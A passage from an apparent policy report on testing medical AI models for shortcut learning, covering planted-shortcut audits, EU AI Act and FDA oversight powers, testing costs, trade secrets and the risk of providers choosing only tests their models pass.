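The search found 13 of the 20 planted shortcuts (65%), but it detected tags much more reliably than blur. For tags, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is 74%. Finding no tag shortcut in the real model is therefore useful evidence that the model doesn't rely on tags, but finding no blur shortcut is almost no evidence that it doesn't rely on blur. The test also needs ordinary copies without planted shortcuts, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by reporting both a tag and a blur in every model.

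Researchers have already used planted shortcuts to evaluate detection methods. Not telling the search team what the shortcut is adds a safeguard, because a team that knows can adjust its method until it finds the shortcut.

A search that passes this check may still miss real shortcuts, which may be fainter than the planted ones or closely tied to the disease. Testers can also plant only the kinds of shortcut they think of. They should at least vary how often the shortcut appears with the disease, since a search that finds a tag on 95% of diseased patients' images may miss one on 60%. Training 40 copies of the model is expensive and requires the original data, so a hospital that buys the model normally couldn't run the check.

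### What European authorities can demand

A regulator may want to check the provider's file for itself. Under the AI Act's market surveillance rules (European Commission, *Article 74*), providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. Access can be remote, and must be relevant and limited to what the authorities need for their tasks. With these data, an authority could count how often each scanner appears with each diagnosis or recalculate the error rates by group.

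Access to source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have either exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. This restriction matters less for detecting shortcuts, because a learned shortcut lies in the weights produced by training, while the source code contains the instructions for training and running the model. Article 74 does not mention weights, so it is unclear whether an authority could demand them to test the model's internal representation.

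Interventions and external tests need only a working copy of the system. General EU product law lets authorities acquire samples of a product and reverse-engineer them, and the European Commission text allows them to do this remotely.

Authorities also oversee live tests before release. The amended Act, in the copy by Osborne Clarke, lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. The authority must approve the plan, but silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules this out. The authority can also inspect the trial unannounced. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Such a trial could reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as Amsterdam's pilot did, though volunteers may differ from the people deployers later use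 the system on.

Equality bodies, the national organisations that combat discrimination, have powers of their own under Article 77 if their government has named them for this purpose. Equinet's guide explains how to use them. Equality bodies can request the documentation that the Act requires. If this isn't enough to show whether a system has violated fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

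In one of the guide's examples, a system's documentation shows that it performs very poorly for certain combinations of demographic groups, but the provider's risk plan doesn't mention the problem. The equality body could then ask the authority to evaluate the system. If the authority found that it broke the Act's rules, the authority would have to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most.

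Equinet's guide predates the Digital Omnibus, which amended Article 77. The article's current title, listed in *Complete legal library*, an online reference on the Act, includes cooperation with market surveillance authorities, so the procedure may now differ from the one Equinet describes. Equinet also warns equality bodies not to expect technical standards to settle whether a particular gap is discriminatory, so they will have to argue that themselves.

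### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft addresses shortcuts more directly than the AI Act does. It explains that a model can learn features specific to a scanner or hospital, and that a ruler in photographs of melanoma can lead to "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics". The FDA calls this AI bias, so its definition covers more than differences between groups of people.

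For a company seeking permission to sell an AI-enabled device, the main recommendations on testing are:

- **Separate data.** Test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply training data, and the developers should not have access to them. At least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.
- **A fixed plan.** The company should set the success criteria, sample size and analysis before the study starts.
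- **Results by subgroup.** These should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, with confidence intervals.
- **The final version.** The company should explain any differences between the model it tested and the one it will sell.

The draft also warns that shortcuts are hard to detect if the test data contain the same ones as the training data. Testing at three new hospitals would not solve this if all of them used portable scanners for their sickest patients. The recommended subgroup analysis by equipment could reveal the problem if each hospital had enough exceptions to this pattern.

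The FDA is more lenient about small groups. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup should test enough people to support it statistically. Otherwise, it needs to test only a "reasonable" number. This avoids requiring samples of 220,000 patients, but it also lets a company avoid the stricter test by making no claim. Requiring companies to label such subgroups "not established" would close this gap.

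Monitoring is another weak point. The agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that enter the market because they are similar to an existing one, though it can make monitoring a condition for some other devices.

None of this is binding, and the FDA would accept other approaches that satisfy the law. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. A year earlier, the FDA had put it on a lower-priority list. The agency is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and in August it invited comments on a discussion paper about evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

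### Cost and trade secrets

Few small companies could afford to test 22,000 patients and train 40 extra models. Manufacturers also object to duplicated work. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations argued that the FDA's draft partly repeats existing guidance.

The cost of testing depends on the claim being tested. Editing 299 CVs, for example, is cheap. A provider that can't afford tests at several hospitals could sell its model only to hospitals where it has tested it. Regulators could also maintain shared test collections, though they would have to keep them secret and renew them so that providers couldn't tune their models to pass.

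European law already lets small companies follow simplified quality management rules, but according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, they must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. This division is sensible because a missed diagnosis is just as harmful when the provider is small.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse testing. A provider can let an authority run a model without handing over its code, and the Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. But confidentiality leaves patients and job applicants dependent on the authority's judgment. The provider could publish the claims, tolerances and results without revealing how the model works, so trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding them.

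### False assurance and tests chosen by the provider

A long evidence file could make a model seem safer than it is. Buyers may shorten "the side marker changes no more than 1% of diagnoses at these hospitals" to "the model has no shortcuts". Clear wording and a visible list of unsupported claims would reduce this risk but not remove it. A provider could also train its model to ignore the tested signals while still relying on others, which is a good reason for regulators to keep some tests secret. Testing would still be useful, because without it buyers would have only the provider's overall accuracy figure.

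The more serious problem is that providers choose most of the tests. Equinet's guide points out that providers define the system's purpose, expected accuracy and foreseeable misuses. Even if the tolerance is fixed in advance, a provider that sets low expectations for a group can meet them while its system does that group considerable harm.

Someone other than the provider should make some of the testing choices. For each system it inspects, an authority could select at least one signal and one test site without telling the provider beforehand. It could ask doctors or the relevant equality body whether the tolerances are acceptable. It could also compare the provider's list of signals with those for similar products. Leaving the scanner off the list would be suspicious if every competitor had tested for it.

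A regulator would need staff who can run tests for spurious reliance and bias and judge the results. New York's enforcement agency missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. A European authority with the same weaknesses might never discover that a provider had chosen only tests its model would pass.
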